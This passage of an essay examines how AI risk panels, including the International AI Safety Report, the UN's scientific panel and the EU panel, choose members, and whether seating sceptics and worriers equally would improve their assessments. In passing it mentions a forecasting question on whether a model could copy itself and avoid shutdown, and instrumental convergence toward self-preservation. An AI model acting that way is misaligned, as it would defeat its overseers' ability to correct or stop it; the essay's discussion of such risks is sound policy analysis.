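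Government nominees had influence over the content of the first edition, though not control. Under the British government's own procedures, the secretariat coordinates edits after the nominees comment, so the government's statement that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" is too strong.

The United States declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report and is not among the 29 nominating nations counted by Bengio and colleagues. This had little visible effect on the writing team. Ten of the 33 writers work at American universities or think tanks, and Bengio could appoint them without any government's permission. Under the IPCC's rules, those ten would have needed a nomination from somewhere other than the US government.

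### What Oxford proposed for the UN

In May 2025, while governments were negotiating the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford suggested a three-layer structure. Its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* describes a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 experts, and four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each. The committee's experts would have no direct ties to industry or government. The Secretary-General would put together a slate from open nominations, and the council would approve it.

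The full paper, by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), allows at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. These experts could contribute subject knowledge, while the committee without industry ties would draft the annual report. The council could review the report and add footnotes, much as government nominees can with the Safety Report.

The plan deals carefully with money and state power. Its limits on industry ties would probably have affected the mix of opinion as a side effect, but the direction is hard to predict because some people leave AI companies, and others stay, because they fear the technology.

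Governments kept the open call and the Secretary-General's slate but dropped most of the rest. The panel they created has a single tier of experts, no council of states and no limit on members from industry.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The General Assembly set up the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) contains these rules on membership:

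- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and don't represent their governments or employers.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
- The Secretary-General recommends members for their expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. He must consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees.
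- Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after their appointment.
- The members elect two co-chairs, of whom one must be from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They may also elect as many as three vice-chairs.

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Inquirer reported that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General announced his list of 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, and the Assembly appointed all of them later that month.

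About one applicant in 65 got a seat, so the selectors had a lot of freedom. None of the published criteria concerns a candidate's position on AI. One advantage is that nobody had to pass a test of opinion to be appointed, but the UN also has no stated standard for telling whether the panel leans heavily in one direction.

The panel is well balanced on the criteria that can be counted. It has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. However, the nationality limit doesn't restrict how many members work in the same country. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, at least seven members have their main posts in the United States, including those listed under Iran, Italy, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most the rules allow. IPCC author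 lists have a similar gap between citizenship and workplace.

The same biographies show a different mix of employers from the Safety Report's. About two-thirds of the members work mainly at universities. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is the only organisation listed that is devoted to AI safety. Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members hold their main posts at big American technology companies. The biographies include people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

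Four out of 40 is a smaller share than the three in 15 to 20 that Oxford would have allowed in a working group. But these four are full members who help to write the main report, and Oxford would have kept them off the committee that wrote it. The limit on affiliation allows each company at most two seats but does not cap the total held by all companies, so under that limit alone 20 companies could fill all 40 seats.

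### The vote

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

The American delegate called the panel and its associated diplomatic forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". That is an objection to having a panel, whoever its 40 members are. The United States also complained that the selection had not been transparent, the Inquirer reported. This complaint has more to do with composition and is somewhat fair, since in its account of the process the UN lists the criteria but doesn't explain how the selectors weighed them.

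Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia nominated. Its delegate said he had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The rule that members serve in a personal capacity is meant to deal with cases like this, but it works only if a member can risk displeasing his employer or government. The Assembly voted on all 40 members as a single list, so Ukraine could not abstain on him alone.

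In the UN's summary of the debate, Mexico praised the panel's "solid balance" in technical, disciplinary and geographic perspectives. Nobody in the summary complained that the panel was too worried about AI or not worried enough. Britain came closest to raising the question of viewpoint when its delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

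The members needed to do this because the resolution has almost nothing on the subject. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The bloc wanted governments to have some administrative guidance over the panel and a bigger part in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. According to Oweke, the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out their own rules on conflicts of interest and on approving reports, which at the IPCC are decided by an assembly of all the member governments.

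### The first report and what it leaves out

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) promises a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This definition applies to how members treat evidence and not to who the members are, so a panel of 40 pessimists could sincerely believe that it met the standard.

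The panel's text represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. Saying so is more candid than implying that all 40 members agreed on everything. But the text, like other joint texts, doesn't show how many members doubted a given sentence, even though the panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden wrote in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the report smoothed over disagreement. They asked the panel to explain how it handles minority positions and how much agreement it counts as consensus. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

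Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report contains no declarations of members' interests. It names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. They prefer the model of the European Medicines Agency, which puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database.

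In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". If the UN had published the declarations alongside the names in February, the Assembly could have considered any such ties before it voted.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had only about three months to write its report, which excuses many of the report's shortcomings. The panel says its next report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027. That leaves the co-chairs time to publish the procedures that Britain asked for.

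### One person at the head of both

On 3 March 2026 the UN panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, had come out a month earlier.

The two bodies overlap in other ways too. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, was India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in July 2025. The UN's nominee at that time was Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. But none of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 Safety Report belongs to the UN panel.

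Tucker and colleagues come close to arguing that this concentrates one outlook. They ask why the UN report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk so much more than the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. These emphases, they write, "mirror the research agendas" of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't name Bengio or question anyone's integrity. They object that the panel hasn't explained how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether catastrophic risk is prominent because the evidence warrants it or because of who served on the panel.

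One detail that supports them is that both reports base their case for action on an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The idea is useful and anyone might adopt it, but it favours acting early, and the two bodies published it within five months of each other. The charge that the UN report neglects present harms is less convincing, because its executive summary covers AI-generated child abuse images, deaths linked to chatbots and the uneven spread of AI's benefits, and its chapters range from agriculture to children's rights.

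In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) is more concerned with how Bengio's roles interact than with his opinions. In April 2025, Britain gave notice that it would award Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition to support the Safety Report. The government assessed the contract for conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but hasn't published the assessment. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British programme that funds research on AI alignment. The programme then awarded LawZero up to £697,756 for a project he leads. The government says the board has no role in choosing grants.

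Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio. Each institution checks its own decision, and none has shown that it considered his roles together. Kahl also raises the possibility that earlier appointments led to later ones. When Britain named Bengio as chair, it cited his seat on a UN advisory board as a credential. Kahl accepts that the public record can't show whether later bodies relied on earlier bodies' choices or independently concluded that he was the best person.

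But Kahl also cites the UN panel as an example of managing this well. Its members came from a large open competition, and the UN assessed their declarations of interests before nominating them and arranged recusals where necessary. His account is compatible with Tucker and colleagues', because the UN can check declarations carefully without showing them to anyone else. Oweke thinks the panel's range of regions and disciplines will allow it to combine technical knowledge with an analysis of AI's effects on society.

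Bengio also has very different powers in the two jobs. At the Safety Report he chooses the writers and decides the wording. On the UN panel he chose none of the other 39 members, who elected him, and he shares the chair with someone known for her work on press freedom and disinformation. The concern that one outlook could dominate therefore applies mainly to the Safety Report, and would apply equally if he had never joined the UN panel.

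Bengio's second post reduces what governments can learn from comparing the two reports, because a second panel is most useful when it is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes. If both reports warn that safeguards are falling behind, a minister should give this more weight than a single finding, since different people wrote the reports, but less than two independent findings, since Bengio led both. The overlap may be temporary. The last term that Kahl could document for Bengio as chair of the Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no renewal.

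### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has a panel with a narrower job. Under the AI Act, its experts advise the AI Office on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, and can alert it to a model that may pose a risk across the EU. The European Commission set out how the panel works in Implementing Regulation 2025/454. The experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, so the UN panel's members from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce could not serve on it. The Act also requires experts to publicly declare their interests. According to Kahl, Bengio sits on this panel as well.

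Independence from providers removes the most obvious financial conflicts, but it may change the mix of views. If researchers at AI companies are on average more optimistic about AI than those at universities, a panel that excludes them will be less optimistic than the field. The Act requires the Commission to ensure fair gender and geographic representation, but not a balance of opinion.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
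| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who nominates | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; nobody formally nominates writers | Individuals apply to an open call; governments may nominate | Individuals apply to an open call |
| Who selects | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
| What the rules balance | "Breadth of views" and backgrounds, with no numbers | Expertise, discipline, geography and gender; at most two members per nationality or affiliation | Geography and gender, among experts independent of AI providers |
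| What members disclose | Names and affiliations; the 2024 principles also call for transparency about interests | All relevant interests, to the UN; the first report included no individual declarations | Interests, in a public declaration |

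## Whether balancing by viewpoint would improve AI risk assessments

None of the three AI panels reserves seats for people who fear advanced AI or for people who think the fear is overblown. A government that distrusts the panels' reports might propose a panel of 20 with ten members from each camp. Critics would call that false balance. That objection would be strong in climate science, but in AI it is hard to say which camp is the minority.

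### The argument against equal seats

The false-balance argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Equal seats give the smaller camp a larger share of the panel than it has of the field.
- Readers take the list of authors as a picture of the field.
- So the list misleads them, whatever the text says.

Giving two camps equal seats overrepresents the smaller one. But the author list can give readers a wrong picture only if they know which author belongs to which camp, and they can't learn that from 20 unfamiliar names. They would probably find out, because a body that balanced its panel to win over doubters would have to advertise the fact. Even then, the list would mislead them "whatever the text says" only if a plain statement, such as "most researchers disagree with half of this panel", didn't correct the impression.

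Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested something close to that last assumption. He showed 393 Americans how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. The economists were close to consensus on two of them. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were split on the other two, including one that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Every participant saw the exact percentages, and some also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side.

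People who read the paired comments saw less agreement among the economists. This effect occurred almost entirely on the statements where the economists did agree. These readers were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Putting the percentages after the comments instead of before them did not change how much agreement people saw.

The effect was modest, and it was weakest when Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement, which is the measure that matters most for author lists. The distortion on that measure was too small to be statistically significant. Readers may therefore remember the numbers fairly well and still feel that the experts disagree.

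Three similar studies used film reviews. Participants estimated the critics' overall score for ten films from a count of good, mixed and bad reviews, and some also saw excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Those who saw the excerpts were worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed on from films that divided them. The effect was nearly twice as large in the version that made participants read the excerpts by asking them to rate each one.

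Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) documented how common paired views were in real journalism. They examined 636 articles on global warming in four big American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Of these, 52.7% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that its causes are entirely natural, Space Daily reported. Max Boykoff later found that by 2005 and 2006 the same papers were no longer far out of line with the science, according to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*

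ScienceBlog reported that Boykoff and Boykoff also classed 78% of the coverage of what to do about warming as balanced. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that the 2004 paper confuses scientific findings with views on what governments ought to do. This criticism is fair, because two people can accept the same climate science and disagree about a carbon tax, and an article that includes both doesn't mislead readers about the science. The same applies to a panel that includes both supporters and opponents of a pause in AI development.

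Both lines of research concern the media, and neither tested author lists. An author list contains no arguments and most readers skip it, so it probably affects the public less than Koehler's comments did. But Koehler's participants saw exact percentages, which readers of a consensus assessment seldom do. The people who study author lists closely are officials, journalists and opponents, such as the congressional committee chairman who examined the membership of the National Academies' climate panel. They plausibly treat the list as representative of the field, but nobody has shown that they do.

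### Does AI have a majority to misrepresent?

About 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, so a panel split evenly on that question would misrepresent them. No survey has found similar agreement on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

The largest survey of machine-learning researchers, from 2023, had 2,778 participants. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which indicates that some participants gave very high numbers.

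A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers said 5% or more, so an appointing body that counted everyone at 5% or above as "concerned" would put at least half of the field in that group. If it drew the line at 10%, the concerned would be a minority. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a survey of such researchers in which roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The appointing body can therefore choose which camp is the majority by choosing where to draw the line, and nothing about the subject gives it a reason to prefer 5% or 10%.

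The wording matters as much as the threshold. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) took part. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Some people must have agreed with both statements, so they could sit on either side of a balanced panel, depending on which statement was used to classify them.

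Field also compared how different professions rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers' average is rough, because they made up only about 9% of the sample and most were recruited through one fellowship programme, but the gap between them and the other two groups is very large for a five-point scale.

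Newer surveys cover people who already work on AI's risks or follow them closely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, ran from September to November 2025. Of the 826 invitees whose replies the organisers could track, 20% took part. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without extra efforts to prevent it. The definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which falls far short of extinction. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. According to the study, people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

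Self-selection can greatly affect risk estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

The most thorough current effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys meant to map the full spectrum of views among experts and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. LEAP also surveys the public and *superforecasters*, generalists with outstanding records of accurate prediction.

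In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Two panel members could therefore look like a worrier and a sceptic when they differ only about how fast AI will advance.

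The answers from different groups are far apart:

| Who answered | Question | Typical answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP's experts, 2026 | Death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
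| Audience at the Harvard event | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | About 50% |

The questions differ, so only the two tournament rows are directly comparable. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report those figures in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and add that the two groups in the tournament barely persuaded each other.

A panel that gives equal seats to sceptics and to people who expect an AI disaster could overrepresent either side, depending on the reference population. Sceptics are the minority among safety researchers but the majority among superforecasters. Each side can therefore cite a survey to accuse the same panel of false balance.

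Balancing a panel by profession probably wouldn't balance its viewpoints. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that LEAP's first three rounds showed few differences between experts and superforecasters and no systematic differences between professions. This seems to conflict with Field's results, but LEAP's professional categories don't separate safety researchers from other computer scientists or think-tank staff. A panel of five computer scientists, five economists, five people from industry and five policy researchers might still lean heavily one way.

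Experts and superforecasters agree more on some narrower questions. The median LEAP expert sees a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster says 70%, so at least half of each group thinks such an event is more likely than not. A panel split evenly on that question would under-represent the people who expect serious harm.

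### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The closest thing to a trial of a balanced AI panel took place in April and May 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know why the tournament's experts and superforecasters had disagreed so much. They recruited 11 "skeptics" who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%, and 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) above 10%.

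The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given good reasons for their forecasts in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The organisers also looked for people who would work well with opponents, so the two groups were probably more reasonable than a random selection from each camp.

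Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each tried to summarise the other's position. Together they looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 and detailed ones on four.

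| Estimated chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Range among sceptics | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Range among concerned participants | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The groups' estimates still didn't overlap at the end. They had changed only slightly, and little of that change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

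The participants seemed to understand one another. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group replied that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue human goals, and that competition pushes companies to be careless.

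Rosenberg and colleagues learned more about the disagreement than about the risk. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances of AI severely damaging humanity within the next 1,000 years, at 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned. They disagreed mainly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

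The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics were wary of long chains of theory but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

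A government could learn from this that the two camps agree about where AI is heading, disagree about when it will get there, and would change their minds for different reasons. A joint estimate would have hidden all of this. The average of the two groups' final means is about 12%, six times the most worried sceptic's estimate.

The study had only 22 participants and no comparison group of 20 sceptics and two worriers, and nobody had to agree on a text. A panel with two or three good sceptics might have identified the same points of disagreement. Such small shifts in belief aren't unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about a third of scholars who had worked with their opponents on joint research reported that beliefs had changed, while 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

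LEAP, from the same institute, is the study's closest successor. It is much larger and has run for more than a year, but it collects separate forecasts and doesn't recruit opposing camps. No later project seems to have had a panel balanced by viewpoint write an assessment of AI risk.

### What a balanced panel might gain

A panel drawn from one camp can miss arguments because its members have never encountered them. Among Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. The respondents least concerned about AI risk were the least familiar with ideas like this, while the safety researchers knew somewhat less about the technical side of machine learning. These results are better evidence that a panel needs both camps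 than that either camp should be dismissed as ignorant.

One-sided panels might also look for the wrong evidence. In *Roots of Disagreement*, the concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. A panel drawn from only one group would probably recommend that governments watch for the developments that matter to that group and leave out the others.

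There is less evidence that the camps' errors would cancel out, since groups that disagree sharply about extinction can still make the same mistake on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The average forecast of a panel split equally between the two groups would have been about seven years late, worse than that of the experts alone. A follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated short-term progress, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

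The political argument is that sceptical governments would be more likely to accept a report if people they trusted had helped write it. This may be true of some governments, but probably not of the United States, which objected to the UN having a panel at all. Ten sceptics might help a minister elsewhere defend the report to a doubtful parliament, since a warning is harder to dismiss when well-known sceptics have signed it.

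### Problems with dividing AI experts into two camps

Someone can expect AI to bring large benefits and also see a 10% chance of disaster, so views on AI don't fit on a single scale from worried to relaxed. LEAP's forecasts of AI's benefits include a ten-year rise in life expectancy if progress is rapid. In April and May 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Among superforecasters, the share was 69.8%, although the median superforecaster thinks a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 is more likely than the median expert does.

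People who disagree about the size of a risk can also agree about what to do, and the reverse. One sceptic in *Roots of Disagreement* thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If the question had been about regulation, the organisers might have put this person in the wrong group.

Some positions fit neither the worried nor the sceptical camp. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect it to change society, but over decades. An organiser filling ten seats with worriers and ten with sceptics would probably count them as sceptics, and readers might then assume they expect AI to change very little.

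It is better to balance a panel one question at a time than to add more camps. For each major question, the organisers check that somebody on the panel can argue each serious answer, and the same person can cover different sides of different questions. Three yes-or-no questions, such as whether progress will be fast, whether advanced AI will be hard to control and whether governments should intervene now, already give eight possible combinations of views. Five questions give 32, more than most panels have seats.

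Labelling experts by viewpoint may itself do harm. In the earlier experiment with a NASA climate graph, people learned less from one another when they could see party logos. An expert whose invitation says "sceptic" may feel that changing their mind would let the organisers down. The label can also be inaccurate. Many of the "skeptics" in *Roots of Disagreement* described themselves as concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The two groups in that study barely converged, but every participant knew which group they were in, so the study can't show whether the labels were the cause.

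Giving each viewpoint equal seats also rewards people for holding a rare view, or for claiming to. A researcher who is unlikely to be picked from the many who worry about AI risk might claim to be a sceptic instead. The usual safeguard is to rely on what people said before they had anything to gain. Rosenberg and colleagues did this by using their sceptics' forecasts from the earlier tournament. A UN panel could use several years of papers, talks and posts, which the National Academies already collect from their members. This would catch most opportunists, but it would favour people who state their opinions in public.

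Finally, panel members can change their minds during their terms, which last three years on the UN panel. LEAP asked its members in mid-2025, and again about nine months later, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of up to 10. About a quarter changed their answers by more than one level, some up and some down, which would be about five people in a panel of 20. The question was about AI's overall importance, not its dangers, but opinions about the dangers may well be just as changeable.

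A panel that starts with ten sceptics and ten members who are more concerned about AI risk could be split seven to 13 by the time it reports, if three sceptics change their minds. Replacing those three to restore the balance would defeat the purpose of having members study the evidence. The organisers could instead ask members for their risk estimates on appointment and again before publication, and print both. Readers might learn more from the three changes of mind than from knowing that the panel began evenly split.

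### Four ways to fill 20 seats

How the field is split determines which seating rule misleads readers. The comparison below assumes that a body using coverage also publishes how common each view is. The NIH conferences used the last rule.

| Rule | Field split 97/3 | Field split 80/20 | Field split 50/50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal seats | 10 and 10: hugely exaggerates the minority | 10 and 10: exaggerates the minority | 10 and 10: accurate |
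| Proportional seats | 19 and 1: about right | 16 and 4: accurate | 10 and 10: accurate |
| Coverage with an explanation | 19 and 1, for example: about right | 19 and 1 would understate the minority to anyone who skips the explanation | 19 and 1 would make an open question look settled to anyone who skips the explanation |
| No declared positions | Split unknown: the minority view is often missing | Split unknown: the minority usually has someone | Split unknown: readers can't see that the field is divided |

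When the field is split 97 to 3, equal seats are the worst choice. They make an expert from the minority 32 times as likely to get a seat as one from the majority, and Koehler's results suggest that printing the true figures wouldn't fully correct the false impression this gives. Proportional seating gives the minority one seat on a panel of 20, where 3% rounds up, but none on a panel of 12, where it rounds down. Coverage avoids this problem. A panel whose members have no declared positions excludes the minority's best-known advocates by design, and it will often have nobody who privately leans towards the minority (more than half the time, if its members resemble the field).

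When a field splits 80 to 20, proportional seats represent it most accurately, provided that someone has measured the split properly. Koehler suggests that presenting experts' comments in proportion to how common their views are might reduce the distortion he found. This supports proportional seating, although nobody has tested it on panels. Equal seats still mislead, though less than when the split is more lopsided. Coverage can now underrepresent the minority, because one dissenter on a panel of 20 makes a fifth of the field look like a fringe.

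If the field is evenly divided, equal seats are also proportional, so the false-balance argument against them no longer applies. The danger is instead *false consensus*. A body could satisfy a coverage rule with 19 members from one side and one from the other, and most readers would conclude that the matter was nearly settled. A panel whose members don't declare their positions looks neutral, but about 12% of such panels would split 14 to 6 or more unevenly by chance, and neither the organisers nor the readers would know.

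Surveys of machine-learning researchers show them divided on extinction risk from AI, between 50-50 and 60-40 depending on the threshold used to separate the two sides. On a 20-seat panel, equal seating would give a 40% minority ten seats instead of eight, which wouldn't mislead readers much. But these figures come from one population, surveyed mainly in 2023. Equal seating could badly misrepresent the views of safety researchers or superforecasters, in opposite directions.

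Equal and proportional seats both commit a body to a ratio that it can't currently defend. Coverage avoids this because the body can report the survey results and explain that they disagree, but it depends on people reading the explanation.

A report on AI risk also covers questions from every column of the table. Few experts would dispute that criminals use AI for fraud, while many disagree about whether people could lose control of advanced systems. No single panel of 20 can match the spread of expert opinion on both questions. However it fills the seats, a body that wants to show readers how experts are divided has to describe those divisions in the text, chapter by chapter.
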